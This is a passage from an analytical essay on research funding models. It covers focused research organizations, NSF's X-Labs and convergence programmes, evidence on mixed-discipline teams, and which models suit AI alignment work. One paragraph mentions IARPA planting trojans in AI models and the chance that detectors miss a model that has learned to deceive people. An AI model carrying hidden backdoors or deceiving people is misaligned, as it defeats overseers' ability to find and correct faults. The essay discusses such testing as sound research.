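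Marblestone said in the December 2025 interview that FROs had improved "the cost-performance of proteomics by 27x already." In the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (July 2026), Daniel Correa, the federation's chief executive, described the result as a 27-fold cut in cost. The figure comes from a PTI preprint, *Increasing mass spectrometry throughput using time-encoded sample multiplexing*, in which Derks, McDonnell and colleagues used nine tags and three staggered starts, so one run of the machine handled 9 × 3 = 27 samples.

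The original 27 therefore refers to samples per run. It is a 27-fold gain only over a machine that handles one sample at a time, but *Increasing the throughput of sensitive proteomics by plexDIA* (2022) had described a method with three tags before PTI existed. Compared with three samples per run, 27 is a ninefold gain, which fits McCarty's description of PTI's progress as "an order of magnitude."

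Samples per run and samples per day can also rise at different rates. Derks and colleagues report more than 500 samples a day, while McCarty puts the older limit at about 100 single cells a day. If those figures are comparable, PTI increased daily throughput about fivefold. *Blood proteomics for quantitative biomarkers of cellular therapies* describes a different kind of tag that lets laboratories combine 18 samples in a batch, and recently 35. They then divide each batch into fractions and run each fraction separately, so processing a batch of 35 is not necessarily faster than PTI's 27 samples in a run.

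Costs fall less than machine time does because a laboratory still has to prepare each sample. If a sample costs $50, with $40 for machine time and $10 for preparation, cutting machine time 27-fold lowers the total to about $11.50, a little over a fourfold saving. McCarty expects preparation to become PTI's main bottleneck as its methods improve.

A fivefold or ninefold gain in two years would still be a very good result. The preprint had not been peer-reviewed, but other laboratories can try the method on machines they already own. The inflated claim matters because Correa used it to argue for $1.5 billion of public money.

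McCarty, whose reporting Convergent paid for, writes that PTI hopes to scale up by at least another factor of 100, after which it "may be possible" to measure every cell in a human brain within a few years. PTI has already achieved a tenfold gain from 100 cells a day, so another factor of 100 would bring the rate to 100,000. At that rate, one machine would need more than 2,000 years to measure the brain's 86 billion or so neurons. McCarty's estimate works only for a brain with about 100 million cells.

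Marblestone told MIT that no other organization could have released the tools that FROs have produced. This is doubtful for PTI. *SynchroSep-MS*, published by another group at about the same time as PTI's work, described a related way of running several separations in parallel, and Slavov's laboratory had made progress on the problem before PTI existed. PTI may have made the new methods available a few years sooner, which would be valuable, but this is a more modest claim than Marblestone's.

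PTI works with academics and contract research companies, and uses its own methods to study neurons from people who had Alzheimer's disease. A five-year term would end in 2028.

### The missing failures

Marblestone and colleagues list nine launched FROs and give an achievement for each. They openly discuss bad milestones and management trouble but name no FRO that closed or missed its main goal. In a 2025 announcement, Convergent described all seven of its publicly announced projects as "successful," although most had years left to run.

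A lack of closures among ten young organizations would not be surprising. If each had a 10% chance of closing early, the chance that none did would be 35%, and even at 20% each it would be 11%. Upfront funding also delays closures, since a struggling FRO can carry on until the money runs out. An FRO that becomes a small nonprofit with few users would count as a transition. Marblestone said in December 2025 that a small number of FROs had become new nonprofits, but he did not say which ones.

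None of the published results has a comparison group, so nobody can yet say what the same scientists would have produced with ordinary grants, or what $35 million would have achieved across 23 smaller projects. The evidence comes mainly from Convergent, its FROs and articles written with their help, apart from AI companies' own reports that they use Lean. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment," and Marblestone thinks people should judge FROs over about ten years.

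A comparison group would not be hard to find. Goldstein and colleagues compared ARPA-E's start-ups with applicants the agency had rejected. Convergent also has applicants who narrowly missed selection, and an evaluator could check how many of their proposed tools someone else later built. If others built most of them within a few years, Convergent's selection test would not be working.

### New FROs in Britain and the United States

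Convergent Research's *About us* page reports almost $400 million from more than 30 funders for almost a dozen FROs. That averages roughly $35 million per FRO, in line with the usual range, although the total may include Convergent's own costs. The funders are mostly philanthropists and foundations, with a few public bodies such as ARPA-E.

Convergent's first big expansion abroad is in Britain, where ARIA paid it, as an activation partner, to find and train founders whose ideas fitted ARIA's opportunity spaces. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five took part in a six-month residency, including one working on hardware for governing AI systems. Convergent Research's *Meridial and Echo Labs aim to build new scientific infrastructure* (April 2026) announced two new FROs, neither about AI safety.

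Meridial, which received an initial £14 million from ARIA, is building a microscope system to follow the connections between brain cells in living animals over long periods. Most current methods sacrifice either scale or detail, or rely on snapshots of dead tissue. Echo Labs received an initial £7 million to develop ways of measuring and forecasting the condition of ecosystems. Both awards are below Convergent's usual range, so the organizations may need more money later, which Marblestone and colleagues found hard to raise. Echo Labs also has the kind of broad aim Marblestone warns founders about, and its success will depend on what it decides to measure. Both organizations were still hiring in 2026. A separate British programme has supported Bind Research, an FRO that studies proteins without a fixed shape, which are hard to target with drugs.

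In the United States, NSF is planning a much larger programme to fund independent research teams. In December 2025 it asked for comments on the programme, then called Tech Labs, with up to $1 billion in funding. In May 2026 NSF renamed it X-Labs and raised the sum to $1.5 billion over ten years. The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems, with proposals due in July (Griffin, 2026, *NSF Stakes $1.5B on X-Labs, an OT-Based Bet on Independent Research Teams*).

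On September 16, NSF opened a third topic, AI for physical systems, and announced two more for later in the year, on biological sequences and new kinds of computing. These completed the list of five topics for 2026. NSF named no winning teams in the announcement. The AI topic covers robots, sensors and machines that learn in the physical world, so a team working on AI alignment would struggle to fit its proposal into any of the five.

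NSF funds X-Labs teams in stages, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call*. A team first gets up to $1.5 million and 9 to 12 months to refine its plan and set up its organization. If NSF decides to continue, the team can receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and further funding after that. NSF pays only when the team shows progress against agreed milestones. This protects public money better than providing five years' funding at the start, but it brings back the fixed milestones that Convergent found unsuitable for research.

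Three years of full funding at the maximum rate would cost $150 million, at least three times as much as a typical FRO, so the whole $1.5 billion would pay for only ten teams. NSF may well fund more teams at lower rates, but each mistake could still be very expensive. Because the preparatory stage takes at least nine months, no team that applied in July 2026 can reach the main stage before 2027.

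X-Labs also has a different purpose from an FRO. NSF wants the teams to turn early ideas into commercial platforms that private investors will pay to expand. Rodriques had advised NSF to support open-source tools and other public goods, because many existing programmes already encourage researchers to start companies. The Lean FRO, whose main product is free, might have struggled in its early years to pass a test based on private investment.

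In defending X-Labs, Correa acknowledges several critics. Pierre Azoulay, whose work on the ARPA model appears above, argued in the journal *Science* that government money may not be the right way to expand independent laboratories. Others fear that X-Labs will take money from university research. Correa replies that X-Labs uses only about 2% of NSF's research budget and that the money comes from a directorate Congress created to fund research in new ways. The timing still makes universities nervous. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* reports that NSF has cancelled or suspended about 1,400 grants since early 2025, and that the White House wants to cut the agency's budget by more than half.

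## Convergence-research funding and the cost of mixed teams

Unlike FROs and X-Labs, which take researchers out of their universities, convergence-research funding pays teams from several disciplines to work on one problem while their members stay where they are. This is much cheaper than founding an organization, but the members still answer to different departments, publish in different journals and often live in different cities. Most of the evidence on the problems this causes comes from teams that NSF and the NIH have funded.

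### What the word adds

Two American reports made "convergence" a term of science policy. *The Third Revolution*, published by a group of MIT scientists in 2011, argued that the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering were merging, and that this would change medicine as much as molecular biology and genomics had. *Convergence*, published in 2014 by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, extended the idea to other fields and looked at what stopped universities from working this way.

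In *Grand challenges and emergent modes of convergence science*, Petersen, Ahmed and Pavlidis (2021) read the 2014 report as a call to combine distant disciplines, not just neighboring ones. Their two older examples are the Manhattan Project, in which physicists, chemists and engineers built the atomic bomb, and the Human Genome Project, in which biologists and computer scientists worked out the human genetic code.

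A project can involve several disciplines without integrating them. In *Assessing the Value of Team Science*, Hall, Stokols and colleagues (2012) distinguish types of research by how much they integrate disciplines. In multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work, researchers exchange ideas but keep the concepts and methods of their own field. In transdisciplinary work, they develop a shared framework that goes beyond any one field. NSF's definition of convergence research, reproduced in Grantable's *Growing Convergence Research*, is close to transdisciplinary work, but it also requires researchers and others with a stake in the problem to frame the questions together from the start.

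In a side-by-side project on an AI system that gives medical advice, a philosopher writes about fair procedures, a survey team asks patients what they want, and machine learning researchers train the system on whichever answers are easiest to turn into data. They can all publish without anyone noticing that the survey recorded preferences the philosopher thinks should not count, such as a wish to be told only good news. In a convergence project, the team would have to settle what counts as a preference before writing the survey.

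### Growing Convergence Research

NSF announced ten "Big Ideas" in 2016, and Growing Convergence Research (GCR) came out of them. The first call for GCR proposals followed in fiscal year 2018.

A GCR team submits a five-year plan. According to GrantExec's *Growing Convergence Research*, NSF rejects proposals that extend a project it already supports. Reviewers consider how well the proposal integrates its disciplines and how the team will manage itself. Within 90 days, winners attend a workshop on working across disciplines. They receive up to $1.2 million for the first two years. Near the end of the second year, they write a progress report and present their work to a panel. NSF will consider a team for the second phase only if it shows "exceptional progress." That phase offers up to $2.4 million over three more years if the agency has the money.

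NSF wants teams to use these grants to prove they can collaborate, and to resolve disagreements about what their fields study and what they accept as knowledge. Teams applying for ordinary grants are expected to have done this already. A logician and a political scientist could spend part of a GCR grant agreeing on what would count as a result. Teams that succeed can then apply for a much larger research center.

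The scheme is still running, and NSF's current grant listing, *Growing Convergence Research (GCR)*, gives a deadline of February 8, 2027, with ten awards expected from $16 million. Ten first phases at the maximum rate would cost $12 million and leave enough for only one full second phase, so most teams' later years would depend on future budgets. In another announcement, NSF reported three new awards, in robotics, agriculture and flood prediction, totaling $3.6 million, which is the maximum for three first phases.

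These sums are small compared with X-Labs, where one team can receive up to $50 million in a year. But GCR covers all of NSF, so an alignment team would not have to fit its proposal into a list of topics. The proposal would still go before a review panel, where mixed and novel proposals have difficulty, although this panel has instructions to value integration.

### The Convergence Accelerator

NSF launched the Convergence Accelerator in 2019 for research that is closer to practical use. People first suggest topics, which must be broad, useful to society and suited to several disciplines. NSF then funds workshops on the promising ones and uses the findings to choose the next year's tracks.

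Teams then apply to a track, each with a named deliverable and a suitable mix of people. Under the 2023 call, NSF offered each team up to $750,000 for a 12-month first phase. For nine months the team follows a curriculum designed to strengthen it and speed up its work. The other three months include a pitch to NSF. In the second phase, the winners build prototypes, plan how to continue without NSF's money, and work on integrating their results with those of other teams in their track. AI Forge's published process has no such integration step.

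The 2019 cohort had two tracks, one on open networks of data and the other on AI and the future of work. NSF gave 43 teams a total of $39 million for the first phase, and in September 2020 chose nine of them, about one in five, to share more than $28 million. The average award was about $900,000 per team in the first phase, more than the later limit, and about $3.1 million in the second.

NSF therefore spent more on trying out 43 teams than on the nine it chose. Staging saves most when the first phase costs much less per team than the second. It cost a ninth as much in the earlier DARPA example, but almost a third as much here. Later second phases seem to have been bigger. According to Chemistry for Sustainability's *NSF leads a $35M federal investment in future agricultural technologies and solutions*, seven food and nutrition teams advanced with $35 million from NSF and the Department of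 Agriculture, an average of $5 million each. Executive Gov (2024) reported that six materials teams also advanced.

The cohort figures show how selective the Accelerator was, but not whether its training and money made the teams more productive. The 34 teams that stopped after the first phase in 2020 would make a good comparison group.

The Accelerator may no longer be taking applications. Granted AI, a grant-search service, found no active call on the program's page in June 2026. NSF had opened a different accelerator the month before (Smith, 2026, *NSF Unveils New Accelerator Program for Underfunded Deep Technologies*).

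### Many disciplines or many universities?

Mixed teams often span several universities as well as several disciplines, so people may blame one for problems caused by the other. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler tried to separate the two in a 2005 study of 62 collaborations from an NSF program. NESCent's reading list *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* summarizes the study. Projects whose lead investigators came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as other projects. Projects with investigators from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped only slightly.

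Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, looked for the reason in a larger group of 491 NSF collaborations. They counted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students, and asked how the teams coordinated. Teams that divided responsibilities clearly and passed knowledge between investigators achieved more. Teams that spanned more universities did less of this and achieved less. In a statistical test, their weaker coordination accounted for the gap in outcomes.

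If that is right, a funder can help by paying someone to coordinate. But the test cannot rule out that weak teams both coordinate badly and produce little. In *Science Policy Research Report*, a 2018 review of the field, Cummings rates his own 2005 and 2007 studies as weak evidence of cause and effect. The review found no experiments on how the size of a science team affects its work.

*Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, by Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013), tracked the publications and citations of 549 research groups from before their projects began until five to nine years afterwards. Larger groups produced more overall, but each extra member added less when the group contained more disciplines or institutions. Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013) reports from the same study that,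 among groups with several disciplines, published output per researcher was 42% lower in groups of 13 than in groups of five.

If each member of a five-person group publishes one paper a year, the group publishes five. A group of 13 would publish 0.58 papers per person, or about 7.5 in total, so the extra eight people add only about two and a half papers. In interviews, members of the large mixed groups complained that they didn't know their colleagues well and had trouble communicating.

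This is compatible with the 2005 result, because that study surveyed investigators about how well their projects had gone, whereas the later one counted papers and examined what happens as a mixed group grows. A team of four disciplines may do well with five people and badly with 15.

How much a team loses by mixing disciplines also depends on the setting. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes a study of 1,415 experiments at the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, where teams with more disciplines published more. The teams all used the lab's magnets, which gave them a common task and a place to meet. That may be why diversity helped there, though the study can't establish it.

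Cummings asks whether a funder with $1.5 million left should support one team of 15 or three teams of five. He expects the single team to publish more if its members can work fairly independently, and the three small teams to publish more if the work needs close integration. This is partly because a larger team has more relationships to maintain. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the team of 15 has 105 pairs, while the three small teams have 30 in total.

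Panels may not take this into account when choosing proposals. Cummings also reports that, among NSF proposals with similar reviewer ratings, those that panels funded had larger teams and more universities than those they rejected. Applicants to a convergence scheme are also tempted to enlarge their teams, because adding a fourth discipline from a fourth university makes a proposal look more ambitious. Cummings recommends requiring applicants to justify the size of their team and explain how they will integrate its work.

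### Tobacco research and the slow start

Hall and colleagues spent ten years following mixed teams at centers for tobacco-use research that the US National Cancer Institute began funding in 1999. Each center had at least three projects, each about the size of an ordinary NIH grant, and money for training, pilot studies and shared services. Each also had to work with the other centers. The study covered the six centers with continuous funding, which ran 39 projects in total.

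It compared these with two groups of ordinary NIH grants on tobacco. One had 21 grants that lasted ten years, like the centers. The other had 39 grants that lasted as long as the individual projects, mostly five years.

| | Center projects | Ten-year grants | Mostly five-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects or grants | 39 | 21 | 39 |
| Papers in year 2 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Papers in year 3 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
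| Total papers by year 10 | 579 | 359 | 251 |
| Average papers per project per year | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| Projects that published nothing | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The centers started slowly. In the second year they published six papers, while the ten-year grants published 28, though there were about half as many grants as centers. The centers overtook the grants in annual output in the third year and in total output by the fifth.

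By the tenth year the centers had published 61% more papers than the ten-year grants, but the centers had almost twice as many projects, and their total included papers from pilot studies, shared services and collaborations between centers. Per project, the two groups published at about the same rate. One scientist with two extremely productive grants raised the ten-year grants' average from 1.09 to 1.70. Most center projects were therefore at least as productive as a typical long grant, and they were much less likely than shorter grants to produce nothing.

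The ten-year grants were a demanding comparison because reviewers tend to renew grants that have already produced papers. But the centers had extra money for shared services, and the study does not compare papers per dollar. Most of its authors worked at the institute that paid for the centers.

Papers are also a poor measure of integration, because a paper with more authors may not combine more people's ideas. The centers' papers averaged six authors, compared with four for the ten-year grants and five for the others, but appeared in journals of similar standing.

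Hall and colleagues suggest several reasons for the slow start. The centers had to set up training and shared services, they employed more junior investigators, and their researchers had to develop a common language and agree on goals. Earlier research on the same centers had found problems with conflict, communication and staff turnover in the first three years. The study doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the delay, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to mixing disciplines.

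The delay matters for any scheme that judges teams early. By the end of the second year, when GCR decides which teams get a second phase, the 39 center projects had published about eight papers in total. A panel that counted papers might have closed a group that later outperformed the others. GCR's reviewers can avoid this mistake by looking for signs of integration, such as a method or experiment that no single member could have designed. A one-year AI Forge project would have ended before the centers had published much.

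Teams that already know each other may avoid much of the delay. *Integrated clinical research ensembles* studied groups of medical researchers that received training in teamwork when they formed. Their publication rates rose almost as soon as the groups began. The members had already worked together on competitive applications for internal grants, so they may have got through the awkward early stage before the money arrived. Cummings and Kiesler studied 3,911 pairs of collaborators and found that pairs who had done a project together before had stronger working ties and were less hindered by distance and differences of discipline.

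### New topics without new people

A funder that asks for research across fields may get papers that span several subjects but whose authors all come from one department. Petersen and colleagues looked for this pattern in brain science, using 655,386 publications by 9,121 researchers. They sorted each paper's topics into six subject areas based on standard medical keywords, and its authors into nine disciplines based on their departments. A paper could then mix topics, disciplines, both or neither.

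After adjustment for team size, the author's career stage and fixed differences between researchers, papers with authors from several disciplines had 8.6% more citations than papers from a single discipline. Papers that mixed only topics had 5.9% more, and papers that mixed both had 16% more.

The difference was larger between distant fields, in this case the study of the brain and mind and the field of technology and computing. Papers that mixed both topics and disciplines across that gap had 5.2% more citations, but papers that mixed only topics had fewer citations than papers that mixed neither. Petersen and colleagues call the topics-only approach a "convergence shortcut." It was spreading by roughly 3% a year, faster than mixed teams were.

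The same shortcut is possible in alignment. Machine learning researchers can write a paper on democratic control of AI without a political scientist, and a keyword search would classify it as interdisciplinary. If the brain results carry over, such a paper is likely to have less influence than one from a mixed team, or even an ordinary machine learning paper.

One weakness of the study is that it uses where people work as a measure of what they know. A neuroscientist who has spent ten years programming still counts only as a neuroscientist, so some of the shortcuts probably came from people who knew both fields. Citations also depend on how many people read a paper, and a mixed team knows potential readers in more departments.

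Petersen and colleagues suspect that big funding programmes encouraged the shortcut. The United States and the European Union both launched brain initiatives in 2013, with few rules about the makeup of the teams applying. From 2014, papers by mixed teams were about 30% less likely than expected from the earlier trend. The citation advantage of papers that mixed both topics and disciplines fell from 19% to 8%, although it seems to have risen a little for distant fields.

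Funding is only one possible cause, since the study has no comparison field without a flagship programme. The regional trends also do not fit a simple funding explanation. In North America, the mixing of distant disciplines peaked around 2009, several years before the American initiative began. In Europe it kept rising, and the European programme was built around computing. It is plausible that a funder gets the mix of people its task requires. If researchers can do the task without colleagues from another field, most will, because finding and keeping such colleagues takes time.

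### What a manager or an employer can fix

Of the difficulties mixed teams face, coordination is the easiest to reduce with money. According to Cummings and Kiesler's evidence, teams from several universities neglect this work. A DARPA manager can pay one performer to do it, as Elliott did, although the performers still belong to different institutions.

A single employer, such as an FRO, removes the boundaries between institutions. Size is still a problem, because the 22 people at PTI make 231 pairs, but an FRO can divide its staff into small groups with managers, which a collection of professors usually can't do. Its staff also work full-time, whereas a professor may belong to several teams at once. Cummings lists the effect of part-time membership as an open question, so the 42% drop in output per researcher may not apply to an FRO.

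*Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams* surveyed scientists in four fields and found more coordination problems in teams that were large, spread out or closely interdependent, or that worked in competitive fields. Scientists who used email more reported fewer of these problems, but neither telephone calls nor face-to-face meetings made a significant difference. Teams with coordination problems may hold more meetings, which would hide any benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to expect too much from a workshop in the first 90 days.

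The slow start is harder to remove. A manager can shorten it by choosing people who have worked together before, but that excludes the pairs who most need an introduction. It is better to pay newcomers for a small joint project first, as DARPA does with seedlings and ARIA did with its discovery projects. An FRO has the same delay, but five years of funding give it time to recover. Frequent reviews can hurt a new mixed team if the manager expects the same early results from it as from an established laboratory.

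Neither a manager nor an employer can give people a shared vocabulary. A logician may use "safe" to mean that a system meets its specification, while a lawyer may want to know who pays when someone gets hurt. A manager who understands both can translate, and colleagues who eat lunch together will probably learn each other's terms faster than those who meet every six months. A physical test like the one HACMS used can also help, because its result does not depend on anyone's choice of words. Cummings notes that studies of team output have not examined how teams resolve differences of language and norms, so nobody can yet tell a funder which method works best.

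Programme managers can do least about how mixed teams affect their members' careers. Cummings (2010), in *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, lists differences between collaborators' institutions, including which journals they consider best, how much credit they give each author and whether they reward work outside the discipline when deciding promotions. A political scientist who spends two years helping to write specifications for AI systems may have one paper at a computer science conference, as the fifth of eight authors, and her department might not count it. *Integrated clinical research ensembles* raises the same worry about medical faculty, who may avoid team research because long author lists dilute their credit.

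A program manager can pay for a political scientist's time and let her publish a separate paper in her own field, but her university still decides whether to promote her. A focused research organization (FRO) can hire her and judge her on the tool she helps build. When the FRO's term ends, she may be applying to the same departments again, with five fewer years of political science work on her record.

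## Which alignment problems suit which model

A funder has to choose a funding model before anyone knows how the work will go, but six questions about the problem can make the choice less of a guess. Some restate the conditions that Azoulay and colleagues set for the ARPA model, such as a goal that a manager can measure. Two others matter mostly in AI: whether general progress will make the plan obsolete, and whether researchers need frontier models (the most capable current systems), which companies don't always share.

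| Question | Program manager | FRO | Convergence funding | Ordinary grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider check the result? | Essential, because the manager drops teams that fail | Essential for the final product | Helpful, but the team can spend its first years devising a test | Peers judge the papers |
| How many approaches are still live? | Several | One, or a few that the same staff can try | Unclear, because the fields disagree about the question | One per grant |
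| How much sustained engineering does it need? | A lot, divided among teams | A lot, in one place | Little | Little |
| Who will use the result? | A known user who can join early | Many users, none of whom would pay for it alone | Several fields and the people affected | Researchers in one field |
| Will frontier AI change the problem? | The manager can move the money | Staff can change the plan, within their skills | Little money at risk, but hard to redirect | Little money at risk, but hard to redirect |
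| Does it need frontier models? | The manager can negotiate for all teams at once | One secure site can serve all the staff | Researchers usually get what any customer gets | Researchers usually get what any customer gets |

The most obvious objection to a DARPA-style programme on alignment is that the field lacks agreed measures. The best reply is that a funder can pay for a measure first, as IARPA did when it had test teams plant trojans in AI models and keep secret which models had them. But testers can plant only the faults they know how to make, so a detector that finds all of them might still miss a model that has learned to deceive people in a new way.

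A funder can judge whether frontier AI will change a problem by asking how much of the plan would still be needed if next year's best model could do all the technical work. Patients would still have to be surveyed about what they want from medical AI, for example, but little of the machine learning that ARIA's cancelled £18 million award was meant to pay for would still have been needed.

Large organizations and AI companies are better placed to work on alignment problems that require access to frontier models. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI writes that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on these models and a lot of computing power. It adds that companies have no advantage in many other kinds of alignment research. This division of labor suits OpenAI, which decides who gets access to its models, but the description is fairly accurate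 for now.

The six answers will often conflict. When they do, a funder should give most weight to whether anyone can check the result and how much engineering the work needs. It can look for users or negotiate access after the work begins, but it can't turn a group of professors into an engineering team.

### Verified software

Funders have already tried several models to get old software translated from C into Rust, a newer programming language. This work is closely related to formal verification. C lets a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers exploit the resulting bugs. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this. Rust's guarantee is much weaker than a proof that software meets its whole specification, but it removes many bugs and makes later proofs easier.

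A program manager makes sense for translating C to Rust because several methods are still competing. DARPA's program on the problem is Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR). One TRACTOR team, drawn from four universities, won $5 million to combine language models with formal methods, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a deliberately simpler tool, in which a language model does the core translation within a fixed strategy. Wallach (2026), who manages TRACTOR, cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion.

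The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed an FRO for the same problem in *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Bradley and Sastry. The FRO would translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source software before 2030 for about $98 million. Bradley and Sastry preferred an FRO to another DARPA project because its independence would help it attract talented people, and because it could take private money and change direction easily. TRACTOR would invent translation methods, and the FRO would apply the best of them and persuade people to use the results.

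This is a good division of labor, and the proposal does well on most of the six questions. The work needs years of engineering, and thousands of companies would benefit, but none has enough reason to pay for it. The weak point is the target, because an FRO could reach 100 million lines by translating easy code that few people use. This is an example of the general objection that milestones reward what is measurable. Bradley and Sastry respond by proposing to track adoption and security as well. But adoption takes years and depends on other people, so a funder who pays by milestone will be tempted to go back to counting lines.

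Their estimate of $2 billion in savings also depends on adoption. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. The expected cost per vulnerability is therefore $27,000. To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 vulnerabilities, or one for every 1,350 lines of code, and users would have to install the new versions.

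The plan called for 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check the translations. Over five years, each engineer would have to check about 6.7 million lines, or more than 5,000 every working day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so software would have to do almost all the checking.

Jarred Sumner's team at Anthropic has since used AI agents for a job of this kind. An unreleased Claude model did much of the work of translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The team translated 535,000 lines in 11 days for $165,000, according to Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*. That is about 31 cents a line. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes 64 copies of Claude working in parallel, with two critical reviews of each change. The agents then fixed about 1,600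 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

The best argument for hiring 43 people for five years, when AI agents translated Bun in 11 days, is that translation is not the main expense. Bradley and Sastry expected checking to take longer than translation, and much of their budget pays for security, infrastructure and help for the volunteers who maintain the software. Bun was also an easier case, because its own developers ran the translation and kept the new code close to the old. Google's security team used AI to translate an image library from C and still needed people to oversee the work (InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing*, 2026).

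This reply justifies an organization, but not the one proposed. Bradley and Sastry budgeted $5 million for AI services, or 5 cents a line, about a sixth of what Bun cost per line. A funder who took up the plan now should probably ask for fewer engineers, more computing and a first term of one or two years.

No one seems to have put up the $98 million for the Great Refactor. IFP reports that it and other philanthropic funders gave Bradley grants to explore founding a nonprofit to do this work. Others have taken on parts of the job. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a coalition whose members contribute engineers and money to fix weaknesses in critical open-source software. A memory-safe version of sudo, a program that controls administrator rights, became the default in the Ubuntu operating system. Weber-Mendez and Gran (2026), in *Four Years of Momentum*, announced a $100,000 grant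 to the nonprofit behind this version of sudo, about a thousandth of what the Great Refactor would cost.

An ordinary grant can also work. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, is funding a three-year PhD at the University of Bristol on automatically translating C to Rust, with matching money from UKRI. In *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026), the company says the problem spans programming languages, formal methods, machine learning and software engineering. One student with experience in several of these areas will work on it, which avoids most of the work of coordinating a mixed team. The student will study, for example, how to tell whether two programs behave the same when the rules of C leave the original's behavior undefined. That question should still be worth answering in three years, because a faster AI model won't settle it.

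A program manager is the best choice for verified software as a whole while proof methods are competing. An FRO should take over once one method has clearly won and its users need someone to maintain it, as happened with Lean. If AI agents learn to produce proofs cheaply with existing tools, neither may be necessary. Good specifications would then be scarce, and a funder could pay the maintainers of important software to write them.

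### An open call and a large nonprofit

Alignment theory rarely has a test as clear as whether attackers can break into a program. Some of the people who ran the largest open call for such research have decided to build a large organization as well.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched a funding call named the Alignment Project. Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that it had more than £15 million, with up to £1 million for each project. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and AISI researchers could advise the teams. OpenAI later added $7.5 million, which brought the fund to more than £27 million. The fund covers subjects from cryptography and economic theory to cognitive science.

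£27 million would pay for 27 projects at the maximum award of £1 million, or 540 at £50,000, which is near the bottom of the usual range. Funding many small projects makes sense when several approaches are still viable and most need little engineering. OpenAI says its money went to good projects that experts had already reviewed but the fund could not otherwise afford. If so, the field lacked money more than ideas, at least for projects of this size.

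The open call is weaker at combining results. Suppose a game theorist on one project discovers that a training method is safe only if AI systems settle into a particular pattern of behavior, and a mathematician on another project can show whether training ever produces that pattern. AISI's advisers can introduce them, but can't require either of them to change their project.

Resolution, a new nonprofit that launched as Sequent, wants to bring people like these together in one building. Its founders come from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They want to raise an initial $100–150 million, about three to four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, and to have 40–80 staff within two years. Each research area will have a director who controls its hiring and direction and reports to Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief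 scientist.

Resolution is much broader than an FRO, with no single product and no announced closing date. It resembles a DARPA programme whose performers all work for one employer, and it has a similar reason to back several approaches, since its founders say any of them could fail. They also argue that separate organizations that share ideas every six months will have very few exchanges before superintelligence arrives, only six if that takes three years.

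Most of the expected benefit of Resolution's bets depends on AI systems doing much of the research, so the bets are less independent than they look. The founders want to check results with both theory and experiments. If each check let through 20% of false results, and the checks failed independently, only 4% would pass both. But if the same AI model runs both checks, it may make the same mistake twice. Resolution plans to have models from different companies check each other, which should help. It also admits that automation may not work in time.

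Resolution's size gives it an advantage in getting access to AI companies' best models. The companies may refuse to share these with an outside group that lacks good security, and one large nonprofit can spread the cost of security over all its projects. Resolution also wants to stay independent because, in its founders' words, "We might need to yell." These aims could conflict, because if Resolution finds only evidence that alignment is very hard, it may have to criticize the companies it depends on for access.

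Another danger is that one person's judgment will dominate a small field. Resolution will give its directors a lot of autonomy, plans to support smaller groups, and may pass money on to them. That only partly addresses the danger, because every director still reports to Irving. Resolution also admits that it will compete with other groups for experienced researchers and does not plan to train beginners.

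The same few people advise and run several of the field's other funders. IFP's advisers on projects like the Great Refactor include Fisher, Clifford, a co-founder of OpenAI and the head of Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. ARIA is also a partner in the Alignment Project. If these advisers overlook the same things, an applicant they turn down may have few other funders to approach. This is a good reason to keep an open call even if Resolution succeeds.

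Resolution's work could also speed up AI capabilities. Irving helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. It became the main alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and therefore easier to sell. To limit this risk, Resolution reviews results for possible misuse before publishing them, though it publishes openly by default. An organization can at least hold back a paper, whereas an open call mostly pays academics whose careers depend on publishing. But a reviewer has to guess how others will use a result, and could easily have approved the early papers on human feedback. Software that automates alignment research might also help automate other AI research, even if no one publishes the software.

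Judged on the six questions, the Alignment Project is the better choice for theory that one small team can pursue with ordinary models. Resolution makes more sense for work that needs several kinds of theory, a lot of engineering and access to frontier models. The case for Resolution would weaken if its divisions turned out to work separately, because a funder could then get the same research from several smaller groups.

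### A roadmap with several destinations

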